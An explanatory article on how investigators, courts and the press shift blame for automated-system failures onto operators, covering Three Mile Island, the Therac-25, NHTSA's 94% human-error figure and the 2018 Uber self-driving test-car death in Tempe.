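# Blaming human operators in investigations of automated system failures

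## How blame settles on the nearest human

When an automated system fails and someone is hurt, investigators, courts, companies and reporters often blame the operator, the person who was running, supervising or using the system at the time. The operator may be a pilot, a nurse, a power-plant technician or the safety driver of a test car. Sometimes the operator is at fault for ignoring warnings or neglecting duties. In other cases the operator had only seconds to act or had misleading instruments, and the people who designed, sold, maintained or regulated the system had far more influence over what happened.

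In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this kind of misplaced blame. The idea had circulated since Elish's preprint of April 2016. A car's crumple zone deforms in a collision, absorbing force that would otherwise reach the people inside. A moral crumple zone is an operator with limited control who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. Unlike the car part, which protects people, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation. Elish says this can happen by accident or by intent.

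Elish describes where blame goes when a computer system leaves nobody clearly answerable. Other writers had already asked why this happens so often, and she does not offer a rival explanation. She cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four barriers to accountability: the many hands that build a system, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and software ownership without liability. Elish focuses on public perception, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal doctrine aside, though she expects perceptions to influence official reports and court cases. She credits automation with making air travel much safer and does not argue against it. She also thinks it reasonable to hold people to account, since a machine cannot answer to society for what it did. But she objects that "human error" generally means the operator's error and leaves out the designer's.

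*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technologies for managing crises, compares the moral crumple zone with the responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. In a culpability gap, for instance, there is nobody to blame, whereas a moral crumple zone puts the blame on somebody anyway, such as an operator who approved a triage category without any means of checking it. However, the term has begun to be used differently. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) applies it to accountability that shifts to an AI agent when regulators describe the agent as making decisions, which is nearly the reverse of what Elish meant.

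### Three Mile Island

Elish's older case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The reactor had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat from the core to a separate secondary circuit, which made steam for the turbine. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the secondary flow. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But the backup water couldn't get through, because somebody had left valves closed on its pipes after a routine test two days earlier. A relief valve also opened as designed to release pressure from the core, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out through it.

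The operators could see little of this. Their instruments indicated that the relief valve had closed, according to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. No instrument showed whether water covered the core, because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank, and wrongly took a high reading there to mean that the core was under water. (Elish describes the missing gauge as one for the steam generator, which does not fit the NRC's account, but in both versions the operators had to infer a level they could not read.) The operators believed that too much water was flowing, so they shut off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

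Elish does not dispute that the operators' actions helped to cause the accident and made it worse, but she also examines the roles of the plant's management and the wider industry. The clogging had been a problem at the plant for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it. Workers were told to test valves and document the tests in ways that cut corners. An NRC official judged that the whole industry neglected valve maintenance.

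Little of that reached the first headlines. On 11 April the *Los Angeles Times* ran "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error" on its front page. An Associated Press story opened with operators who couldn't tell what state the reactor was in and had turned a small accident into a serious one. It mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. About four months after the accident, *Time* reported the NRC staff's findings under the title "Human error is to blame". The same article mocked the utility's film for visitors, which attributed the accident to "equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures". The company had an interest in citing several causes, since the operators were its own employees, but its list was closer to the later expert accounts than the magazine's title was.

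According to *Physics Today*, the presidential commission under John Kemeny found "people-related problems and not equipment problems" behind the accident. By "people" the commission meant the utility's managers and the NRC as well as the operators. It named inappropriate operator action as the major factor that had made an incident serious, but it also made clear that the operators were not entirely to blame, and pointed to their training, their procedures and the control room. Elish focuses on another of the commission's sentences, which says the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". Read alone, that sentence implies that the people were at fault and the machinery was not, and a reader who has seen the headlines will assume the people were those in the control room.

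Elish offers little evidence about public opinion. She cites two headlines, one wire story, and a journalist's remark in a 1999 documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. These sources establish that the story of operator error existed and lasted twenty years, but she does not try to measure how widely people believed it.

### The Therac-25

Elish also describes a case in which the operator escaped blame. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating tumours, which the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history from lawsuits and regulators' files. The previous model had independent circuits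 and mechanical interlocks to keep the beam safe. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Related software faults were later found in the previous model, where they had injured nobody because the hardware prevented it. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded residual programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

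The overdoses could easily have been blamed on careless technicians. According to *The Operator Interface*, an account of the machine's controls, operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, and the manufacturer then let them copy data across with a quick series of carriage returns. Many errors only paused the machine, and the technicians, who typed fast, pressed a single key, "P", to proceed. Elish writes that a rapid series of wrong commands made the machine deliver a dose while the screen indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. Philip D. Sarin, in his abstract of Leveson and Turner's article, grants that operator error sometimes played a part but puts the software and the manufacturer's practices first. In June 1986 a *New York Times* headline also attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake".

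The technicians who operated the Therac-25 escaped blame, but not because of a thorough inquiry. For most of a year its manufacturer, AECL, denied that there was anything to explain. When the first patient told the technician that she had been burned, the technician replied that this was not possible. In February 1986 AECL wrote to a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, although it had known since the previous July of one in Hamilton, Ontario. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March, AECL made the same claims and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed a second patient, and the software fault was then discovered. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective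 on 2 May. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents as a whole.

Elish uses the contrast to identify some conditions under which she expects a moral crumple zone to form. It is most likely in the days after a highly publicised accident, when reporters need a cause and no investigation has finished. The Therac-25 overdoses came to light slowly. Elish says they became public nearly two years after the first overdose, but this cannot be right, because the headline she quotes appeared only about twelve months after it. Her point still holds, because the FDA had found the machine defective seven weeks before that headline.

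Blame also depends on what the operator could tell. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients in pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it, and to an outsider, someone in that position seems to have missed a chance to act. Finally, the Therac-25 plainly failed to work as designed, and such an obvious product defect attracts blame. Elish argues that the system at Three Mile Island performed as designed and that the design was at fault. That is harder to accept because a valve jammed, unless "the system" means the automatic controls, which did respond as intended. Her conditions are based on a handful of accidents and are best treated as hypotheses.

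### Why the search stops at the operator

An inquiry can blame the operator without anyone acting in bad faith, because the operator acts last. At Three Mile Island, the gauge had been missing since the plant was designed and the valves had been closed two days before the accident, but the operators shut off the pumps during the emergency. An investigator who works backwards from the damage comes to the pump shutdown first.

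Every cause has causes of its own, so investigators must choose how far back to go. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error in industrial plants, observed that analysts in practice stop when they reach an event that is familiar enough to count as an explanation or one they know how to fix. Operator error meets both conditions. People are known to make mistakes, and an organisation can retrain or dismiss someone within a month, while a new control room takes years. The stopping point therefore depends partly on the investigator, and an interface designer and a chief pilot can trace the same chain of events back to different causes. Elish notes that the aviation safety expert Jerome Lederer complained in 1974 that "pilot error" did not explain why an accident had happened. He wanted separate categories, including one for errors induced by the aircraft's design.

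The law can assign responsibility to a human before any accident happens. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Elish reports that courts have consistently treated this authority as the basis for liability. The rule has a good purpose, because someone aboard must be able to decide in an emergency, and the same regulation lets the pilot break other flight rules when an emergency demands it. But the rule is decades old, and computers have since taken over much of the flying. Elish argues that pilots now share control with these systems, but the assignment of responsibility has not changed to reflect this.

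Certification also directs blame toward the pilot. Regulators approve an autopilot as equipment, separately from the person who will use it. Under the certification standard, the autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the handover itself. If a confused handover causes an accident, as Elish argues happened in the Air France crash of 2009, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only component left that can have failed.

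*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes employers who, when they add an AI tool to risky work, make a professional responsible for catching its mistakes. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient must not take, the blame falls on the nurse who now has to check its output. Kroll and colleagues see a precedent in early factories, where owners and machine designers blamed injuries on misuse by workers until engineers began to fit guards that mechanically forced safe use. People also tend to check an automated system less once they have seen it work reliably, a tendency called automation complacency. For this reason, Kroll and colleagues consider human backups generally ineffective, and they base this view on decades of research into vigilance.

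### What different inquiries are for

Whether an inquiry is wrong to stop at the operator depends on its purpose. A safety investigation is meant to prevent future accidents. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for investigating aviation accidents, makes prevention the sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. A safety investigation that concludes only that the operator erred does not serve that purpose, because the next operator will be using the same control panel.

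In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove a particular defendant's guilt, as in the case against the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A bad design matters only so far as it bears on that person's guilt, and a conviction does not show that nobody else contributed. Civil courts decide who must pay for the harm and can divide the damages among several parties. Civil cases also tend to end early. In one Therac-25 suit, lawyers tried to question the programmer, but the parties settled before they could. A regulator decides whether a product or a licence holder meets the rules, so the FDA could call the Therac-25 defective without finding anyone guilty.

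Company inquiries are the fastest and the least independent. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL's engineers settled on a faulty microswitch as the cause, changed it and told customers that the machine was now safer, but four more overdoses followed. Inquiries also hinder one another. Leveson and Turner found that fear of liability keeps the details of serious engineering mistakes out of public view, and safety investigations need those details most.

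The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, is the main body that investigates transport safety in the United States. It can recommend changes but cannot punish anyone. Its reports name a probable cause, which is the action, failure or condition, or combination of them, that the board judges to have brought the accident about. They may also name contributing factors, which made the accident more likely or more severe but in the board's judgement were not its main cause. No formula separates the two, and the board's members vote on the wording and sometimes dissent. Neither is a finding of fault, and US law keeps the board's reports out of evidence in suits for damages. Newspapers are free to treat the findings as blame, and their headlines usually mention only the probable cause. If the NTSB had reported on Three Mile Island, it could have named the shutting-off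 of the pumps as the probable cause and the missing gauge as a contributing factor, or the other way round, from the same facts.

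## The claim that human error causes most accidents

Like investigators of a single accident, researchers who compile accident statistics must choose whether to attribute each accident to the last action or to the conditions behind it. Their results are often reported as a single percentage. The best known is the claim that human error causes 94% of car crashes, which comes from a two-page statistical summary by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015).

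### How researchers coded the crashes

The numbers come from a survey that Congress authorised in 2005. Between July 2005 and December 2007, researchers listened to emergency radio and drove to crash scenes before the police had cleared them. They interviewed drivers and witnesses and inspected the vehicles and the road. The survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that brought out an ambulance crew and left at least one car or other light vehicle needing a tow. NHTSA weighted the 5,470 crashes in its summary to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

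NHTSA's report to Congress, the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), explains how researchers coded each crash as a simple chain of events. They first identified the critical event, such as a car running off the road, that made the collision unavoidable for a driver of reasonable skill. Then they chose the critical reason, the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain. They normally chose one per crash and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment. NHTSA conceded that this choice could be subjective. The researchers listed anything else they noticed as an associated factor, without judging whether it had contributed to the crash.

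In one of NHTSA's sample cases, a woman in a pickup truck accelerated to pass a minivan on a wet, curving highway, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch (less than a millimetre) of tread left, and she had felt the back of the truck slip. The researchers listed the tyres and the rain as associated factors, but gave the critical reason as the driver's decision error of driving too fast for the conditions, even though NHTSA had picked the case to illustrate a vehicle deficiency. In another case, a woman drove past a stop sign that was completely covered by leaves, and the researchers assigned the critical reason to the sign rather than the driver.

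Investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, with a margin of error of about two points. They assigned it to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment, such as ice or glare, in another 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. Of the drivers' critical reasons, 41% were recognition errors, such as inattention or failing to look properly. Another 33% were decision errors, such as speeding or misjudging a gap, and 11% were performance errors, such as overcorrecting. A further 7% were "non-performance" errors, mainly falling asleep but also heart attacks, which few people would call human error. Other errors made up the last 8%.

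The 2% figure for vehicles is probably too low. The researchers mostly judged vehicles from the outside, so they could see a bald tyre but not a worn part inside the steering. NHTSA cautioned that its vehicle statistics might not reflect internal faults. A Maine resident nevertheless cited the 2% to state legislators as a reason to doubt that vehicle safety inspections do any good.

NHTSA also wrote that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", and that assigning it to a driver was not meant to blame the driver. Bryant Walker Smith notes in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* that several NHTSA officials had earlier told him they deliberately avoided speaking of causes when they discussed the survey.

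### The case for automated cars

Other officials were less careful. NHTSA said on its own web page on automated vehicles that their potential to save lives was "rooted in one critical and tragic fact", that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) collects many similar statements. Elaine Chao, then the US transportation secretary, said on television in January 2018 that human error causes 94% of accidents. Ohio's transportation department wrote that automated vehicles would remove human error. In February 2020 the president of the state highway officials' association told a Senate committee that human error caused over 90% of fatal crashes.

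These speakers changed the claim by presenting the critical reason as the cause and by describing crashes in general as serious or fatal. In the survey, fewer than 1% of the drivers died and about 48% were unhurt.

The Ohio argument also assumes that no new errors replace the ones automation removes. Smith points out that automation shifts some error from the driver to the designer. An automated pickup might have slowed down on the wet curve, but it would still have had bald tyres, and its engineers would have had to anticipate them.

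On 18 January 2022, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the Associated Press that the statistic was misleading and that the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, should stop using it. According to TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, she called it dangerous because it relieved everyone except the driver, including the department, of responsibility. NHTSA replied that it would revise the wording, and took the figure down within days. In Streetsblog's interview *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), Homendy said that developers of automated vehicles had seized on the number to argue that their cars would fix the problem. She did not offer a percentage of her own, and said that road users do have a responsibility to make safe decisions.

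The figure has stayed in use. Marc Green has updated his page *Accident Statistics on Driver Error* since the removal, and he writes there that he is answering a growing number of people who cite the figure. He finds Homendy's complaint ironic because he thinks the NTSB blames individuals in much the same way.

### Older figures of the same kind

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, attributed 88% of the 75,000 industrial accidents he had reviewed to workers' unsafe acts and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions. He considered the remaining 2% unpreventable. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, 12,000 of the cases came from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers, who had an interest in the result. *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation* (2021) questions what the percentages mean, since unsafe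 acts and dangerous conditions were the only causes Heinrich assigned.

*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) quotes the rule behind Heinrich's coding, which told investigators to stop at "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause". Heinrich was thus instructing investigators to do what Rasmussen observed them doing by habit. Nobody can check how Heinrich applied the rule, because his records are lost. A co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book told Manuele that he had only the earlier editions to work from.

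Manuele prefers a rule associated with the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, which attributes 85% of problems to the system, which is management's responsibility, and 15% to the worker. He says the more than 1,700 incident reports he has reviewed support a similar conclusion. But this rule has the same weakness as Heinrich's, because it divides 100% between two causes that usually act together.

The Indiana Tri-Level Study of 1979 found that human errors were a definite or probable cause of 90 to 93% of the crashes it examined. David Shinar, one of its researchers, later complained that people cited it "for the wrong reason". As Green quotes him, the study identified behaviour that, "had it been different", would have prevented the accident, and it never claimed that this behaviour was the cause. Such behaviour was necessary for the crash, but a crash can have many necessary conditions. The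 study also covered only a small part of the country, and NHTSA considered it seriously outdated by 2008.

Estimates usually attribute 70 to 80% of aviation accidents to human error. *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis* takes this range from earlier literature, so it isn't based on a single coding rule. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB said it had cited the crew's actions or inactions as causal or contributing in most fatal airline accidents. It acknowledged that deficiencies elsewhere in the aviation system can affect how crews perform. *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports*, an independent analysis of accidents between 1996 and 2003, also found human error to be the most common single factor. Management and regulation appeared in many of the reports too, but more often as contributing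 factors, so a count of probable causes alone omits much of what the investigators found.

Holden's *People or systems* (2009) argues that safety managers still focus on individuals, although theorists have largely abandoned that approach. According to Green, Holden examined 27 NTSB investigations and found that the board had attributed the accident to a person in 26 of them. *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, found a much lower share in a later set of reports. It counted probable causes that rested on an individual, allowing half points, and had reached 8.5 out of 17 by May 2021. It included a pilot's "aggressive takeoff maneuver", for example, but left out a mid-air collision that the board attributed to the limits of pilots' eyesight and to missing cockpit alerts. The board's practice may have changed between the two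 sets of reports, but the counting rule could also account for much of the gap.

### One hundred crashes with several causes

To see why the counting rule matters so much, suppose that 100 crashes each had two or three factors, and that removing any one of them would have prevented the crash.

| Number of crashes | Driver error | Road factor | Vehicle fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
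| 25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Crashes with this factor** | **94** | **75** | **60** |

Driver error was necessary in 94% of the crashes, a road factor in 75% and a vehicle fault in 60%. These figures add up to 229% because each crash is counted under two or three of these factors.

Now suppose a researcher can record only the last failure in each crash. If the driver's error came last whenever there was one, and the other six crashes are split evenly between roads and vehicles, the researcher will attribute 94% of the crashes to drivers, 3% to roads and 3% to vehicles. A highway engineer who saw only those numbers would conclude that better roads could prevent only 3 of the 100 crashes, when they could prevent 75.

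A Pennsylvania study of 91,773 workplace injuries in 1953 recorded more than one cause per case. Manuele reports that it attributed 92% of nonfatal injuries to hazardous mechanical or physical conditions and also found unsafe acts in 93% of them. It attributed 94% of fatal injuries to hazardous conditions. Someone could have quoted only that last figure to claim that machinery and buildings cause nearly all deaths at work.

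In their survey, NHTSA's researchers found at least one road-related factor for 16.3% of vehicles and at least one fault in 6.8% of vehicles, both far less than in the example. These figures cannot be used in the table because they are shares of vehicles rather than crashes, and the researchers did not determine which factors had mattered.

### What the figure gets right

Driver behaviour matters, and the figure's critics mostly accept this. Green thinks drivers cause many accidents and perhaps most. If looking up from a phone would have prevented a crash, persuading drivers to look up is a sensible way to prevent crashes, even if the road also had faults. The survey itself contains evidence that driver behaviour matters. About 23% of the fatigued drivers made at least one performance error, against 11% of those who were not fatigued. The comparison is imperfect, since all of these drivers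 had crashed and it was not known whether 28% of the drivers surveyed were fatigued, but the difference is large.

Another of Green's objections seems too strong. He suspects that NHTSA counted an error whenever avoiding the crash was humanly possible, even if few drivers would have managed it. He bases this on the phrase "last chance", which does not appear in NHTSA's summary. The survey's definition of a critical event also refers to reasonable driving skill. Hindsight bias may still have made researchers quicker to see errors, because they knew a crash had followed.

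A driver's error can also be a reason to design cars that tolerate such mistakes. NHTSA ran the survey largely to guide the development of crash-avoidance technology. The agency proposed evaluating electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, using the 22% of crashes in which a vehicle ran off the road.

Road design can also contribute to crashes that are attributed to drivers. Streetsblog describes a driver who turns fast at a badly lit junction and kills a pedestrian. The posted limit is 30 miles per hour, but the engineers built the road for 40 and gave it wide corners that allow fast turns. If engineers rebuilt the junction, the driver might still fail to yield, and a researcher would still assign the critical reason to the driver, but the pedestrian might well survive. Deaths could fall by half while the share of crashes attributed to drivers stayed at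 94%.

For the same reason, the figure is little help in judging whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. A better test is to compare crashes per mile for the two groups on similar types of road, at similar speeds and in similar weather, allowing for minor crashes that human drivers never report. This comparison does not require anyone to decide what caused each crash. Driverless cars could prove safer even if human error caused only half of today's crashes, or less safe even if it caused all of them, because the software might make more mistakes than the people it replaced. Crash counts are not enough without the number of miles driven. The rise in automated-vehicle crashes that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety warned of in January 2022, as TTNews reported, could have reflected worse driving or just more vehicles on the road.

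## The Uber test-car death in Tempe and the prosecution of its safety driver

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed, but she was looking down and saw Herzberg too late. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. The county charged her with negligent homicide, while Uber faced no charge.

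The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account of the crash, drawing on the car's sensor data, the cabin video and phone records.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
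| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
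| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the "bicycle" will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
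| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes the wheel | Starts to steer left at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The changing labels mattered because the system used them to predict where an object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever it changed the label. After each change, it therefore treated Herzberg as a newly detected object, although she had been crossing the road the whole time. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

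By the time the system recognised the emergency, it could avoid her only by braking harder than Uber allowed. The limit was 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 g, although the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. In such emergencies, the system delayed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second. If it still could not avoid a collision after the delay, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

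Vasquez looked up before the alert sounded, after looking down for about five seconds. The cabin video shows that she often looked down. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of road.

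### The job Uber gave her

The XC90 came from the factory with a system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the car was driving itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

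Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. When Vasquez started training in 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet on the dashboard and gave both tasks to the driver. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more cars on the road. The sole operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had no colleague who might notice a hazard or object to phone use.

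Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times in all. Uber required operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal while the car drove itself. Repetitive monitoring like this encourages automation complacency, and the NTSB found that Uber had no effective measures against it.

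Uber prohibited operators from using phones while operating a car, covered the ban in training, and could dismiss anyone who broke it. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors seldom watched the video unless someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber kept no record of how many videos it had checked, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

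Some of these problems were quick to fix. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It left Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing its own. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point when the car had hit the victim. By then Uber knew which crash it had to prevent, and it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. But before the crash, it could have kept the second operator and checked the cabin video without any new technology.

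### What an attentive driver could have done

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. When the radar first detected her, the car was finishing a long curve. Drivers in a curve do not usually look far outside their own lane, so even a careful driver might have missed her then. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site, just as Herzberg entered the lane beside the car's. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped before reaching her. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

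This estimate seems cautious. A stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g takes about 2.1 seconds, and the NTSB appears to have subtracted that figure from the time remaining before impact. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. The car would need about 70 feet to stop, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. If the brakes took full effect at once, a driver could have begun braking almost a second later than the NTSB allowed and still stopped in time. Slowing down without stopping might also have given Herzberg time to get out of the way.

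Visibility was better than the public might have thought from the dashboard video, in which Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the collision. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that the street lights lit her path well enough for a driver to see her. In a police test, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet. The officer was looking for a pedestrian, however, so an ordinary driver might not have noticed Herzberg from that far away.

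In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, rejects the NTSB's conclusion. He argues that "many or most normal drivers" would have hit Herzberg, and that very few people supervising an automated car would have avoided her even while watching the road. He cites her dark clothes, her approach from the side and the slower reactions of people who monitor automation. At the start of the same page, however, he claims only that "some normal drivers" would have failed, which is compatible with the NTSB's finding. He also stresses that a pedestrian was unexpected there. But Uber had trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, partly with motorised dummies on a closed course, and Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

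Another difficulty is that a safety driver who sees someone in the road may first wait to see whether the car will brake by itself, while an ordinary driver would just brake. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The NTSB based its estimate on an attentive driver and did not allow for this hesitation, which could have used up much of the available time. Even so, an operator who had been watching Herzberg for two or three seconds would probably have braked soon enough to reduce the force of the impact.

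### The ranking of causes

In November 2019 the board gave the probable cause as the vehicle operator's failure to monitor "the driving environment" and the automated system because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. A test had found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood. The central reservation had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath, alongside signs against crossing on foot. The city removed the bricks after the crash.

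Green agrees with nearly all of the board's analysis but finds its choice of probable cause astonishing. The board wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Green argues that if almost anyone in her position would have become inattentive, the cause lies with the company that created the position. Uber had far more time and money than Vasquez to prevent the crash. He suspects the board simply chose the human action closest to the impact.

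The board's findings were logically consistent, because an action can be predictable and still cause a crash. Vasquez also did more than lose concentration. The cabin video shows her taking a phone from a backpack and placing it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive, and a television show began streaming on her account a few minutes before the car reached a public road. The board described the 26.5-second glance as deliberate. Months of uneventful laps may explain why she thought it was safe to look away, but she knew the rule against phones.

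The board never explained why it ranked Vasquez's inattention above Uber's failure to guard against it. Timing alone cannot explain this ranking because, as Green points out, Herzberg's crossing and the software's errors also happened in the last few seconds, but the board ranked the crossing as a contributing factor and left the software, which it criticised in its findings, out of its statement of causes. The crash would probably not have happened if Vasquez had been watching, if a second operator had been in the car or if Volvo's braking had been on. The same evidence would have supported a probable cause that named both Vasquez and Uber.

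The board also aimed its remedies at organisations, addressing its six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber and an association of state motor vehicle officials. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a concurring statement that Uber had become complacent too, since it dropped the second operator when testing seemed to be going well. In the same statement he repeated the claim that driver error is involved in more than 90% of crashes. Jennifer Homendy, who later objected to the 94% figure, was one of the three board members who signed the report.

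Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. She received much of the blame for a failure that Uber had made more likely, but she had a working brake pedal and a clear view of the road.

### The criminal case

The Tempe police obtained records from Hulu, a streaming service, showing that Vasquez's account had streamed the talent show *The Voice* for 42 minutes that night, ending at 9:59 p.m. (Claims Journal, 2018). Vasquez had told federal investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the dashboard tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the previous 19 minutes.

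Her lawyers later gave a different account, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee. They said she was only listening to the show, and that Uber permitted this. They also alleged that police and prosecutors had given the grand jury false information on this point, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*.

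The published evidence does not settle whether Vasquez was watching the show or reading work messages. The Hulu records prove that the show was streaming, but the phone in the console was outside the camera's view, so the video cannot show what was on its screen. The lawyers also said both phones were in different places from those Vasquez had first described. Her chance of seeing Herzberg was the same whichever screen she was looking at, but her guilt might not have been, because reading an employer's messages during a shift is easier to excuse than watching television. Uber would also share the responsibility if it expected operators to read those messages while the car was moving.

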